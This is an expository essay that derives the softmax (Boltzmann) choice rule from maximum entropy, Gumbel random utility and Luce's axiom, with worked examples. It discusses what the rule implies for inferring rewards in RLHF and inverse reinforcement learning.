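# Where the softmax choice rule comes from: maximum entropy, Gumbel noise and costly information

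## The softmax choice rule and the quantities used to derive it

The softmax choice rule is a formula for the probability that a person picks each of several options, based on how much each is worth to them. Better options get higher probabilities, but every option has some chance of being picked. The formula comes from physics, where Ludwig Boltzmann used it in 1868 for the probability that a system is in a state of a given energy. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce brought it into the theory of choice in 1959. Economists call it the logit model, and the name "softmax" comes from John Bridle's 1989 work on neural networks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls it Boltzmann rationality and describes it as the most common model of noisy choice in machine learning.

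Write u(i) for the value of option i, the number that stands for how good the option is for the chooser. The probability of picking i is then

P(i) = exp(β u(i)) / Σ exp(β u(j)),

where the sum runs over every option j in the choice set, the options from which the person makes one choice. Dividing by the sum makes the probabilities add up to 1. The constant β, the rationality coefficient, sets how sharply choice follows value. At β = 0 every option has the same chance, and as β grows without limit the chooser takes the best option every time.

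Three options worth 0, 1 and 2 will serve as the example throughout. At β = 1 their exponentials are 1, 2.718 and 7.389, which add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Other values of β give other mixtures:

| β | P(worth 0) | P(worth 1) | P(worth 2) | Mean value | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.000 | 1.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.186 | 0.307 | 0.506 | 1.320 | 1.020 |
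| 1 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 | 1.575 | 0.832 |
| 2 | 0.016 | 0.117 | 0.867 | 1.851 | 0.441 |

Entropy, defined below and shown in the last column, measures how spread out the choices are. At β = 1 the chooser gets 1.575 on average, while the best option gives 2, so the loss is 0.425. In *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, Pitis (2026) gives an upper bound on this loss. For one isolated choice among n options, the bound is (log n)/β, which is 1.099 here. Pitis also proves that raising β never lowers the average.

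### Two options, and the formula run backwards

When the choice set holds only A and B, the rule simplifies to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B)))).

The logarithm of the odds of A over B equals β times the difference in value. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s as a way of scoring tournaments. The Elo chess rating system uses the same formula with different units. In the running example, a person choosing between the options worth 2 and 1 picks the better one with probability 0.731, and between those worth 2 and 0 with probability 0.881.

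Developers of AI systems mostly use the model in reverse, estimating rewards from observed choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a system's objective comes from people's reactions to its behaviour rather than from a reward an engineer wrote in advance (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Typically an evaluator sees two outputs and marks the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a program that assigns each output a number, so that the Bradley–Terry probabilities match the recorded preferences as closely as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this step as logistic regression on reward differences. It treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation and does not claim that human values are literally single numbers or that choices literally follow a logistic curve.

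The origin of the formula matters for this inversion because if the formula's form is wrong for the person, the system misreads what the person values. Suppose someone prefers A to B in 88 comparisons out of 100. At β = 1, Bradley–Terry turns that into a value difference of log(0.88/0.12), or about 2. But the person might always be able to tell which is better, yet stop paying attention in 24 of the 100 comparisons and flip a coin. This also gives 88 choices of A, whether A is slightly better or far better, so the 2 measures inattention rather than the difference in value. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, make the strong general claim that if the softmax rule cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, observed behaviour alone will not lead to the correct reward. Simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021) support this concern. In one, a simulated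 person heads for a modest reward because the larger one lies beyond the few steps that the person looks ahead. A system that assumes the softmax rule would take this route as evidence that the modest reward is not much worse than the large one. Across the simulations, wrongly assuming the softmax rule reduced the accuracy of the inferred rewards far more than differences between kinds of irrationality did.

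Bradley–Terry is a substantive assumption, though these points don't make it a bad choice in every case. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) describes it as a standard assumption in RLHF that commits the developer to a particular noise structure, and also presents a method for preferences without noise.

### What choices reveal under the rule

The choice probabilities depend only on differences in value. Adding 10 to each value in the running example multiplies every exponential by exp(10), which cancels when one divides by the sum. Options worth 10, 11 and 12 therefore get the same probabilities as before, 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. As a result, an evaluator who thinks both answers are excellent and one who thinks both are terrible can produce identical comparisons. The econometrics text *Chapter 3 Static Discrete Choice Models* explains that this limitation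 holds for every model in which the chooser takes the option with the highest value plus a random term, whatever the distribution of that term.

Adding a constant to every value leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, but doubling every value changes them unless β is halved too. Values of 0, 2 and 4 at β = 0.5 give the same probabilities as values of 0, 1 and 2 at β = 1, so choices identify only the product of β and the scale of value. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) is therefore imprecise when it calls reward under Bradley–Terry "scale-free" because only differences count. Pitis concludes that any claim about the right β is meaningless until someone fixes the scale of the rewards.

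If the fitted differences for one evaluator are twice those for another, the first may care twice as much or may be twice as consistent. For this reason, Choice Modelling Academy's course slides, *Day 1 Session 2 A The multinomial logit model* (2025), warn against comparing estimated coefficients across studies. Treating some judgements as more reliable than others therefore requires something besides the choices. RLHF usually avoids the issue by using one fixed β for everybody, according to Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*. In their alternative, a language model estimates how likely each judgement is to reflect a cognitive bias, and β falls from near 1 towards 0 as that estimate rises.

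The rule also has a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the odds between two options do not change when other options are added or removed. Dividing P(i) by P(j) gives exp(β(u(i) − u(j))), which does not depend on any third option. In the running example, the odds of the option worth 2 over the option worth 1 are 0.665 to 0.245, or 2.718. Removing the option worth 0 changes the probabilities of these two options to 0.731 and 0.269 but leaves their odds the same.

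Many reasonable-looking rules lack this property. One, known in reinforcement learning as ε-greedy, picks the best option most of the time and a random option otherwise. If the chooser picks at random 30% of the time from options worth 0, 1 and 2, the options worth 0 and 1 each have a probability of 0.1, so the odds between them are even. Removing the option worth 2 makes the option worth 1 the best available. Its probability is now 0.85, against 0.15 for the option worth 0, so the odds are more than five to one even though nothing about these two options has changed.

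Luce proved that IIA in turn implies the softmax rule, but the economist Gerard Debreu soon objected that IIA fails for very similar options. With only two options, IIA imposes no constraint because there is no third option to add or remove. Pitis points out that any increasing function of the value difference then satisfies it, so IIA alone does not imply the exponential form in pairwise RLHF comparisons.

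### Entropy, relative entropy and mutual information

The derivations rely on three measures of uncertainty, all of them in natural logarithms here. Entropy is the average of minus the log probability:

H(p) = −Σ p(i) log p(i).

One can think of −log p as the surprise at seeing an outcome with probability p, which is larger for less likely outcomes, and of entropy as the expected surprise. Entropy is zero if one option is certain. A fair coin has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693, and three equally likely options have an entropy of log 3, or 1.099, which is the maximum for three options. In the running example, the surprises are 2.408, 1.408 and 0.408 for the options worth 0, 1 and 2. Each is 1 less than the one before because, under the softmax rule, −log P(i) falls by the same amount that βu(i) rises. Weighting the surprises by their probabilities, 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and adding them gives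 an entropy of 0.832.

Relative entropy, also known as KL divergence, measures how far one distribution p departs from another, q:

D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i)).

Relative entropy is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The relative entropy of the running example to an even three-way split is 1.099 − 0.832 = 0.266 (calculated before rounding the two terms). Swapping the two distributions gives 0.309, so relative entropy is not a distance in the ordinary sense. If p gives some probability to an option that q rules out, the relative entropy of p to q is infinite.

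Relative entropy can also measure how wrong a model of a person is, which lets us ask how much harm a slightly wrong choice rule does. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) measured the model's error by the relative entropy of the person's real choice probabilities to the assumed ones. They proved two contrasting results. The first applies when actions vary continuously. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person who differs arbitrarily little from the model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. The example is contrived, though, because the person departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions.

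Their more hopeful theorem assumes that the log probability of each action is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters, both for the person and for the model. Roughly, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla must not switch to vanilla because chocolate got better. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most 2/c times the average relative entropy, where c measures the strength of the curvature. So a nearly correct choice rule is guaranteed to be good enough only under that condition. Hong and colleagues argue that many natural biases satisfy the condition, but give a simple navigation problem that violates it.

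Mutual information is the average amount by which learning one variable reduces the entropy of another. Suppose that one of two options is better and that each is equally likely to be the better one, which gives an entropy of 0.693. A friend who is right three times in four tells you which is better. The probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25 and the entropy falls to 0.562, so the mutual information between the tip and the better option is 0.131. It would be 0.693 if the friend were always right and zero if the friend were right half the time.

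The same quantity can describe a person's choices. Suppose the options worth 0, 1 and 2 are behind three doors, with all six orders equally likely. Whatever the order, the person chooses the options worth 0, 1 and 2 with probabilities 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. An onlooker who does not know the order gives each door a one in three chance of being chosen, so the entropy of the choice is 1.099. For an onlooker who knows the order, it is 0.832. The mutual information between the order and the choice is the difference, 0.266. This equals the relative entropy of the running example to an even split, because mutual information is always the average relative entropy of the choice probabilities in each situation to the choice probabilities averaged over all situations.

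### Four accounts of the randomness

Pitis lists six independent axiomatic derivations of the softmax form, along with several looser motivations. Most of the justification for the form comes from four arguments. All four can assign a probability of 0.665 to the option worth 2, but they differ on what the remaining 0.335 represents.

The maximum-entropy argument attributes the randomness in choice to the modeller's ignorance. A modeller who knows only the average value that a person obtains should spread the choice probabilities as widely as that average permits. The random-utility argument attributes the randomness to noise in the person's valuations. The person always takes the option that seems best at the moment, but the noise changes which option that is. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) recovers Bradley–Terry in this way by assuming that the difference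 between two noisy scores follows a logistic distribution. In the third argument, the person has a default way of choosing and incurs a penalty, measured in relative entropy, for departing from it. In the fourth, rational inattention, the person does not know at the outset what the options are worth and incurs a penalty for each unit of mutual information acquired in finding out.

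## Maximum entropy: softmax as the least committal guess about a chooser

In *Information Theory and Statistical Mechanics*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1957) proposed a general way to turn partial information into probabilities. If all you know about an uncertain quantity is a few averages, you should adopt the distribution with the highest entropy among those that have these averages. Jaynes called this distribution the least biased estimate possible on the given information, and "maximally noncommittal with regard to missing information". Someone with no information treats every outcome as equally likely, while someone with a little should, as the Santa Fe Institute Press explains in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, base inferences on all of it and nothing else. Any distribution with lower entropy is more concentrated than the averages require, so a modeller who adopts it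 claims knowledge they lack.

Jaynes was writing about gases, but his principle can be applied to choice by replacing the states of the gas with options and energy with value. The modeller knows what each option is worth to a person and how much value the person gets on average, but not how often the person picks each option.

### From an average to the softmax rule

Suppose the person choosing among the earlier options, worth 0, 1 and 2, gets an average value of 1.575. Many sets of choice probabilities give that average. If the person never takes the worst option, the probabilities are 0, 0.425 and 0.575, and the entropy is 0.682. If the person never takes the middle option, they are 0.2125, 0 and 0.7875, and the entropy is 0.517.

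All the other candidates lie between these two. Moving probability from the middle option to the other two, half to each, leads from the first candidate to the second without changing the average. Entropy rises at first and then falls. It peaks where the odds of the middle option over the worst equal the odds of the best over the middle, so each step of 1 in value multiplies the odds by the same factor, which is the exponential form. At the peak, the worst, middle and best options have probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and the entropy is 0.832.

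The method of Lagrange multipliers, which finds a maximum under constraints by attaching a price to each constraint, extends this to any number of options. Write m for the average value. The modeller maximises

−Σ p(i) log p(i) + α(Σ p(i) − 1) + β(Σ p(i) u(i) − m),

where α is the price on the requirement that probabilities add up to 1 and β is the price on the average. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each p(i) is zero:

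−log p(i) − 1 + α + βu(i) = 0, so p(i) = exp(α − 1) exp(βu(i)).

The first factor is the same for every option and the probabilities add up to 1, so it must equal 1/Σ exp(βu(j)). This gives the softmax rule. Shalizi (2006), in *Maximum Entropy Methods (MaxEnt)*, follows the same steps for a gas, with one multiplier for each measured quantity.

The average alone then determines β. With x = exp(β), the average in the running example is (x + 2x²)/(1 + x + x²). Setting this equal to 1.575 gives 0.425x² − 0.575x − 1.575 = 0. The positive root is x = 2.717, so β = ln 2.717 ≈ 1.00.

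In this derivation, β is how much entropy the modeller gives up per unit of extra average value. Raising the average from 1.575 to 1.585 lowers the highest attainable entropy by about 0.01. The same algebra applies when a person incurs a penalty for departing from a default way of choosing, but β is then a property of the person, whereas here it only reflects what the modeller knows.

### Why entropy and not another measure of spread

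The use of entropy to measure how noncommittal a distribution is needs a justification. One defence treats the modeller's problem as a game. The modeller announces probabilities q, the person chooses option i, and the modeller loses −log q(i), a penalty called log loss that measures how surprising the choice was under q. The modeller knows the average value the person gets but not the choice probabilities, and wants to minimise the worst-case expected loss.

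*Game theory, maximum entropy, minimum discrepancy and robust Bayesian decision theory* (Grünwald and Dawid, 2004) gives a short proof that the maximum-entropy distribution is the best announcement, and traces the result back at least to Flemming Topsøe in 1979. Under the softmax rule, the surprise at option i is log Σ exp(βu(j)) − βu(i). This is linear in the option's value, so the average surprise depends only on the average value. In the running example, the average surprise is 2.408 − 1.575 = 0.832 for any real choice probabilities that give an average value of 1.575.

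Every other announcement has a higher worst-case expected loss, because its expected loss is above 0.832 if the person does choose by the softmax rule. Suppose the modeller announces probabilities of 0.05, 0.325 and 0.625, which also give an average of 1.575. The expected loss is only 0.748 if the person never takes the worst option, but it is 1.007 if the person never takes the middle one.

The guarantee depends on the penalty being log loss. If the penalty is instead the squared error of the announced probabilities, known as the Brier score, the safest announcement for an average of 1.575 is 0.046, 0.333 and 0.621. These probabilities rise linearly with value, not exponentially. Grünwald and Dawid work out the general theory, in which each penalty has its own version of entropy and its own family of safest distributions. They regard log loss as clearly appropriate for some problems, such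 as designing codes. There is also some case for using it in reward learning, because fitting a choice model by maximum likelihood minimises log loss. But developers want to recover the right values, and the first theorem of Hong, Bhatia and Dragan showed that a model can predict choices very well and still estimate reward badly.

John Shore and Rodney Johnson offered a different defence in 1980, based on consistency. They considered methods that revise a prior distribution when new averages come in. They required such a method to give a single answer that doesn't depend on how the modeller labels or measures the outcomes. The answer also had to be the same whether the modeller treats two separate systems together or one at a time, and whether a subset of outcomes is treated on its own or as part of the whole. They argued that the only method that meets these requirements is to choose the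 distribution with the lowest relative entropy to the prior. When the prior is uniform, this is the same as maximising entropy.

The requirement about separate systems excludes most rivals. Suppose a person makes two unrelated choices, each between a better and a worse option, and picks the better one 75% of the time in each. Maximum entropy gives a probability of 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.5625, to getting both right and 0.0625 to getting both wrong. Suppose we instead measure spread by the sum of the squared probabilities, as the Brier score does, where a smaller sum means more spread. The most spread-out answer is then 0.5 for both right, 0.25 for each way of getting one wrong, and zero for both wrong. This implies that a person who errs on the first choice never errs on the second, which nothing in the information suggests.

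The 1980 proof had a gap. Johnson and Shore (1983), in *Comments on and correction to "Axiomatic derivation of the principle of maximum entropy..."*, reported that their axioms do not single out the method when outcomes are discrete, as they are in a choice among a finite number of options. They fixed this by adding an axiom, which seems hard to object to, that the prior stays the same if the new information already agrees with it. Toda (2011), in *Unification of Maximum Entropy and Bayesian Inference via Plausible Reasoning*, reaches the same method from other premises. He derives log(q/p) as the information gained when the probability of a proposition goes from p to q, then requires the reasoner to gain as little information as possible on average while respecting everything known.

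The philosopher of physics Jos Uffink objected in 1995 that the requirement about separate systems is too strong. A modeller who knows that two choices are independent should treat them as independent, but Shore and Johnson require this even when the modeller only lacks information about a connection. Uffink argued that with the weaker requirement, a whole family of measures, the Rényi entropies, meets the requirements. The sum of squares belongs to this family, and it gives sensible answers for both choices once the modeller is told they are independent. So the exponential form follows from consistency only if having no evidence of a connection should lead to the same conclusion as having evidence that there is none. Many statisticians accept that, but it is an assumption beyond consistency.

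Maximum entropy can also disagree with Bayes' rule. Grünwald and Dawid warn about this, citing Uffink and the philosopher Teddy Seidenfeld, and concede that their generalisation inherits the problem. Suppose a modeller first regards every set of three choice probabilities as equally plausible, then learns that the average is 1.575. The remaining candidates lie on the line between the two extremes above and are still equally plausible, so the Bayesian estimate is the midpoint, which gives probabilities of 0.106, 0.213 and 0.681. Softmax instead gives 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665.

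Defenders answer that the two methods handle different kinds of information. *The Zen of Maxent as a Generalization of Bayes Updates*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, presents maximum entropy as the way to update on an expected value, which is not the kind of event Bayes' rule conditions on. A commenter on *Putting in the Numbers*, another LessWrong post, similarly argues that being told a die's expected roll is 5/2 need not be read as information about the die's unknown weights, as the Bayesian calculation assumes. That reading is quite natural for people, though, because a person with stable habits has unknown choice frequencies, much as a die has unknown weights. The Bayesian midpoint is therefore a serious competitor here.

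### Inferring rewards from routes

So far the modeller has known the values and worked out β, but in reward learning the values are unknown. Brian Ziebart and colleagues adapted the maximum entropy argument to this problem in 2008, in work on taxi drivers' routes. Their method is a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrated behaviour.

Ziebart and colleagues describe each route by features, such as its length or the number of turns, and assume that a route's reward is a weighted sum of its features. The weights are unknown, but the features can be counted. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng pointed out in 2004 that a system whose routes match the driver's average features earns the same average reward as the driver, whatever the weights are. Many distributions over routes match those averages, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy.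 The Lagrange calculation now has one multiplier for each feature, and the probability of a route is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features, with the multipliers as weights. These multipliers serve as the inferred reward weights.

Suppose a driver has four routes home, one for each combination of fast or slow and quiet or busy. The driver takes a fast route 73.1% of the time and a quiet one 88.1% of the time. The maximum-entropy distribution treats the two features as independent, so the multipliers are the log-odds, 1 for fast and 2 for quiet. The four routes then have rewards of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax rule gives them probabilities of 0.644 (fast and quiet), 0.237 (slow and quiet), 0.087 (fast and busy) and 0.032 (slow and busy). A driver who never takes the slow, busy route could have the same two averages, and the model would still give that route a probability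 of 0.032 unless the modeller added a feature for the combination.

Maximum entropy doesn't change how one fits such a model. Shalizi notes that, within a family of exponential distributions, the maximum likelihood parameters make the expected averages match the observed averages. A developer who fitted a softmax rule over routes by maximum likelihood would therefore get the same weights without using the maximum entropy argument.

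The rule is harder to apply when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a person chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a coin flip that pays 2 or 0. If we weight each whole history, including the result of the flip, by the exponential of its value, the safe option has weight exp(1), or 2.718, and the gamble has weight 4.195, the average of exp(2) and exp(0). The person then gambles with probability 0.607, although the two options are worth the same on average. Worse, the model gives the lucky result a probability of 0.881 once the person gambles, as if the person could choose how the coin lands.

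In 2010 Ziebart and colleagues replaced ordinary entropy with causal entropy, which adds up the entropy of each action given only what the person has seen by then and leaves out the entropy of the coin. The solution works backwards from the end. Each action has a score Q, equal to its immediate reward plus the average score V of the situations it can lead to. The score of a situation is V = log Σ exp(Q), and the probability of an action is exp(Q − V). The gamble and the safe option both have Q = 1, so each now has a probability of one half.

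This fixes the problem with luck, but V still favours actions that lead to more options, which one might not want. Suppose one door leads to a single option worth 2 and another leads to three options, each also worth 2. The second door has a V of 2 + log 3, or 3.099, and the model predicts that people take it 75% of the time, because all four routes are equally likely and three of them go through that door. A person who only cares about reaching something worth 2 has no reason to prefer either door. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) mentions in a footnote a variant that scores an action by the best reward obtainable after it, and that variant splits the doors evenly. The two models agree when there is only one choice to make but can differ when there are several in a row.

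### A fixed shortfall, and whether it amounts to satisficing

Jeon and colleagues apply the softmax rule to a wide range of behaviour. On their account, a person who compares two robot movements, demonstrates one, pushes the robot's arm or switches it off is choosing from a set of options, and each choice is evidence about reward. To justify the rule, they assume that a person's expected reward falls short of the best available reward by an amount ε, and they maximise entropy under that constraint. This gives the softmax rule, and a larger ε means a smaller β. In the running example, ε is 0.425.

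Jeon and colleagues describe this person as satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, and conclude that satisficing and the softmax rule are "in fact equivalent". But Simon's satisficer, as they explain, picks an option above some satisfactory threshold. They replace this condition on every choice with a condition on the average.

In the running example, a satisficer with a threshold of 1 accepts the options worth 1 and 2 but not the option worth 0. If this is all the modeller knows, maximum entropy gives each acceptable option a probability of one half and the other option zero, for an average value of 1.5. A softmax chooser with the same average has β = 0.83 and picks the unacceptable option 11.6% of the time. This chooser also picks the option worth 2 more than twice as often as the option worth 1, while the satisficer treats them alike. A system that watches a satisficer can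 learn which options clear the threshold, but not which acceptable option is better. Jeon and colleagues establish the narrower result that, for a given choice set, each shortfall corresponds to exactly one β.

That correspondence differs between choice sets. The table shows results first with the shortfall fixed at 0.425 and then, for comparison, with β fixed at 1.

| Values in the choice set | P(best) if the shortfall is 0.425 | β if the shortfall is 0.425 | Shortfall if β = 1 |
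|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.665 | 1.00 | 0.425 |
| 0, 1 | 0.575 | 0.30 | 0.269 |
| 0, 2 | 0.788 | 0.655 | 0.238 |
| 0, 0.5 | 0.150 | about −3.5 | 0.189 |

If the options are worth 0 and 0.5, a person whose average shortfall is 0.425 must take the worse one 85% of the time, which hardly describes someone with a fixed degree of competence. A fixed shortfall also fits that description poorly when the option worth 0 is removed from the running example. The remaining pair, worth 1 and 2, has the same gap as the pair worth 0 and 1, so it also gives β = 0.30. The probability of the best option therefore falls from 0.665 to 0.575, whereas the softmax rule with β = 1 would raise it to 0.731. A person with a fixed shortfall thus violates IIA, even though the softmax rule describes their behaviour within each choice set.

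One could let the shortfall vary, but to keep β at 1 it would have to take exactly the values in the last column, and those can only be obtained from the softmax rule itself. Jeon and colleagues allow a separate β for each type of feedback, such as corrections and comparisons, but one type still covers many choice sets.

A better repair is to fix one average for all the person's choices together. Suppose the first three choice sets in the table are equally common and the modeller knows only that the average shortfall across them is 0.311. Maximising the average entropy under this constraint gives β = 1 in every set, because one constraint has one multiplier. The repaired argument gives the rule that developers use, but it no longer starts from a person who aims for a satisfactory result in each choice, so it has lost most of its connection with Simon.

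### Which average, and over which options

All of this assumes that the fact the modeller knows is an average value. Uffink's second paper, from 1996, is about this step, which he called the constraint rule. Shalizi follows him in calling it "completely unmotivated in logic or probability theory". The choice of which fact to record makes a large difference. Suppose a person's true choice probabilities are 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665, and three modellers each record one true fact about these choices and then maximise entropy.

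| Recorded fact | P(worth 0) | P(worth 1) | P(worth 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average value is 1.575 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.665 |
| The average squared shortfall is 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.342 | 0.592 |
| The best option gets 66.5% of choices | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.665 |

The last row is the ε-greedy rule, which therefore has as good a maximum-entropy derivation as the softmax rule. Every choice rule that gives each option some probability has one. Shalizi points out that you can obtain any distribution you like by constraining the average of its logarithm.

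In *The Principle of Maximum Entropy*, a LessWrong discussion of Uffink's papers, one participant replies that the average is a premise, and that the principle gives the beliefs to hold if you know the average. If you know something else, you should use that instead. This is a fair defence of Jaynes, but it doesn't support the softmax rule until somebody explains why the average value is what we know. Another participant observes that for gases, an outside physical theory identifies average energy as the relevant quantity.

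Inverse reinforcement learning can partly justify matching average features. If reward is a weighted sum of features, matching the driver's average features is enough to match the driver's average reward. This doesn't show that drivers spread their remaining choices as widely as possible. The derivation by Jeon and colleagues has no comparable justification. A developer sees the person's individual choices but doesn't know what the options are worth to that person, so can't know how far the person falls short of the best one. Shalizi contrasts the physicist, who can measure only a few totals for a gas, with the data analyst, who has every observation. An analyst who constrains everything observed and then maximises entropy gets the observed frequencies back.

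The answer also depends on how the modeller counts options. Suppose the modeller splits the option worth 0 into three versions that the person regards as equally bad. With five options and the same average of 1.575, maximum entropy gives β = 1.41. The three bad versions have a combined probability of 0.127, up from 0.090, and the best option has 0.702, up from 0.665, even though nothing about the person has changed.

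When options vary continuously, the modeller can't count them and must supply a base measure, which sets how much weight each region of possibilities has before any constraint applies. One participant in the LessWrong discussion gives an example from chemistry. A constant A in a rate equation can also be written as exp(a), but treating every value of A as equally likely is inconsistent with treating every value of a as equally likely. The same problem arises with robot movements, which can be described by the angles of the joints or by the position of the hand. Jeon and colleagues define entropy relative to a base measure F, but they give no reason in their derivation to prefer one F to another.

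The usual remedy is to minimise relative entropy to an explicit prior q. The choice probabilities are then proportional to q(i) exp(βu(i)), and giving each of the three bad versions a third of a share restores the original answer, so relabelling no longer matters. But the modeller has to say where q comes from, and the plain softmax rule follows only if q is uniform over the options as listed. Toda gets a uniform prior from the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to propositions when one's knowledge doesn't distinguish them. For routes or movements, we are then back to the question of how to divide them up.

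### From a modeller's guess to people's behaviour

Jaynes held that his estimates were the best anyone could have made from the information available, whether or not they agreed with experiment. A forecaster can accept that, but a developer who wants to learn what someone values needs the choice rule to be roughly true of that person, and the best guess from one average may be far from true.

Maximum entropy does sometimes describe real frequencies, as Shalizi explains. If we draw very large samples from a uniform distribution and keep only those with a certain average, almost all of them will have frequencies close to the maximum-entropy ones, by Sanov's theorem. Among sequences of 1,000 choices that average 1.575, those with frequencies of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665 outnumber those with 0, 0.425 and 0.575 by a factor of more than 10⁶⁰. The softmax rule would therefore describe people who chose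 completely at random and whom we kept only because they happened to average 1.575. Real people reach that average by paying some attention to what the options are worth, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

The original physics doesn't carry over either, because people choosing between options don't draw value from a shared, fixed supply. A small system in contact with a large environment follows Boltzmann's formula because the two share a fixed total of energy. Each unit of energy the system takes reduces the environment's number of possible states by a constant factor, which produces the exponential.

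Suppose instead that a person takes the best option 57.5% of the time and otherwise picks at random from all three. The average value of their choices is also 1.575, but their probabilities are 0.142, 0.142 and 0.717. A modeller who knew only the average would guess 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. This guess is fairly close, since the relative entropy of the person's choices to it is 0.04. But a developer who saw all the choices and used the softmax rule to fit values to them would conclude that the options worth 0 and 1 are equally good.

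## Random utility: softmax from Gumbel noise and Luce's axiom

In a random utility model, each option's total is its value plus a random term, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this kind in 1927 to explain why people who compare two weights, or two samples of handwriting, don't always give the same answer.

Thurstone tentatively assumed that the random terms have a normal distribution. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, quotes him as suggesting that "triangular and other forms of distribution might be tried". In 1959, Luce imposed a condition, IIA, on the observable choice probabilities and made no claim about what happens inside the person. The softmax rule follows from IIA in a few steps. It also follows from Thurstone's model, but only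 if the random terms have a Gumbel distribution.

### From IIA to an exponential

Suppose IIA holds. Take any option as a benchmark and let v(i) be the odds of option i over it. By IIA these odds are the same in every choice set, so within any choice set the probabilities are proportional to the v's:

P(i) = v(i) / Σ v(j).

This is Luce's theorem. In the running example, with the option worth 0 as the benchmark, the v's are 1, 2.718 and 7.389. We can always define u(i) as log v(i), and the softmax rule then follows from IIA alone. But then "value" is just a name for the log odds of choosing an option over the benchmark, and β has no separate meaning.

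If we measure value in some other way, such as in money, IIA permits other rules. For example, a person who picks options with probabilities proportional to their value also satisfies IIA. This person picks the better option with probability 0.667 when the values are 1 and 2, and with probability 0.522 when they are 11 and 12. A softmax chooser would pick the better option with the same probability in both cases, because the gap is 1 in both. So the softmax rule needs a second assumption, that the odds depend only on the difference in value. University of Chicago's *Conditional Logit Models* (2023), a set of lecture notes, uses a related assumption called additive separability, under which the log-odds of an option over a benchmark equal a term for the option minus a term for the benchmark.

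Pitis gives a short proof that the two assumptions force an exponential. Let ψ(d) be the odds of one option over another that is worth d less. Take a three-way choice in which A is worth d₁ more than B, and B is worth d₂ more than C. The odds of A over C are the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, since P(B) cancels. A is worth d₁ + d₂ more than C, so

ψ(d₁ + d₂) = ψ(d₁) ψ(d₂).

This is Cauchy's multiplicative equation, and it determines ψ at every fraction once we know ψ(1). Two steps of 1 make a step of 2, so ψ(2) = ψ(1)². Two steps of ½ make a step of 1, so ψ(½) is the square root of ψ(1). The same reasoning covers every other fraction. Pitis also assumes that better options get higher probabilities, so ψ is increasing, and this leaves only one possible value at each irrational number. Writing β for log ψ(1) gives ψ(d) = exp(βd), and the softmax rule follows.

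The proof needs three options because it multiplies odds from a single set of probabilities. With two options, the only constraint is that the odds of A over B are the inverse of the odds of B over A. Suppose a person compares three options in pairs and picks the better one with probability Φ(d), where d is the gap between the two and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If the options are spaced 1 apart, the odds are 5.3 for each neighboring pair and 43 for the best over the worst. The product of the two smaller odds is 28, not 43, but this is consistent because the person makes the three comparisons separately. If the person chooses among all three options at once, the odds of the best over the worst have to equal the product of the other two, so the odds can't be 5.3, 5.3 and 43.

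The proof also assumes that the rule covers options of any value. If the only options were worth 0, 1 and 2, the odds for a value difference of ½ would be undetermined.

Luce's argument shows what follows if people satisfy IIA, but not why they would. Pitis doesn't need such a reason, because he uses the axioms to say how an artificial agent should choose. Luce wanted to describe how people choose, and a mechanism that produces IIA would help with that.

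### From Gumbel noise to the softmax rule

A random term X has a standard Gumbel distribution if the probability that it is at most x is exp(−exp(−x)). Its mean is 0.577 and its standard deviation is 1.283. The distribution has a longer tail to the right, so the noise makes an option look far better than it is more often than it makes one look far worse.

Suppose the person takes the option with the highest βu(i) + X(i), where the X's are independent. Dividing by β doesn't change the choice, so the person also takes the option with the highest u(i) + X(i)/β. In units of value, the noise therefore has a standard deviation of 1.283/β, which is larger when β is lower.

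To find the probability that option i wins, set β = 1 and suppose that its total is t. Another option j falls short of t if X(j) is below t − u(j), which has probability exp(−exp(u(j) − t)). Since the noise terms are independent, we multiply these probabilities over all the other options. The density of option i's own total at t is

exp(u(i) − t) · exp(−exp(u(i) − t)).

The second factor has the same form as the probabilities for the other options. Writing S for Σ exp(u(j)) over the whole choice set, including i, the product of everything is

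exp(u(i)) · exp(−t) · exp(−S exp(−t)).

It remains to integrate over all possible totals t. Substituting z = exp(−t) turns exp(−t) dt into −dz, and z runs from infinity down to 0 as t rises. So

P(i) = exp(u(i)) ∫ exp(−Sz) dz, with z from 0 to infinity, = exp(u(i)) / S.

That is the softmax rule with β = 1.

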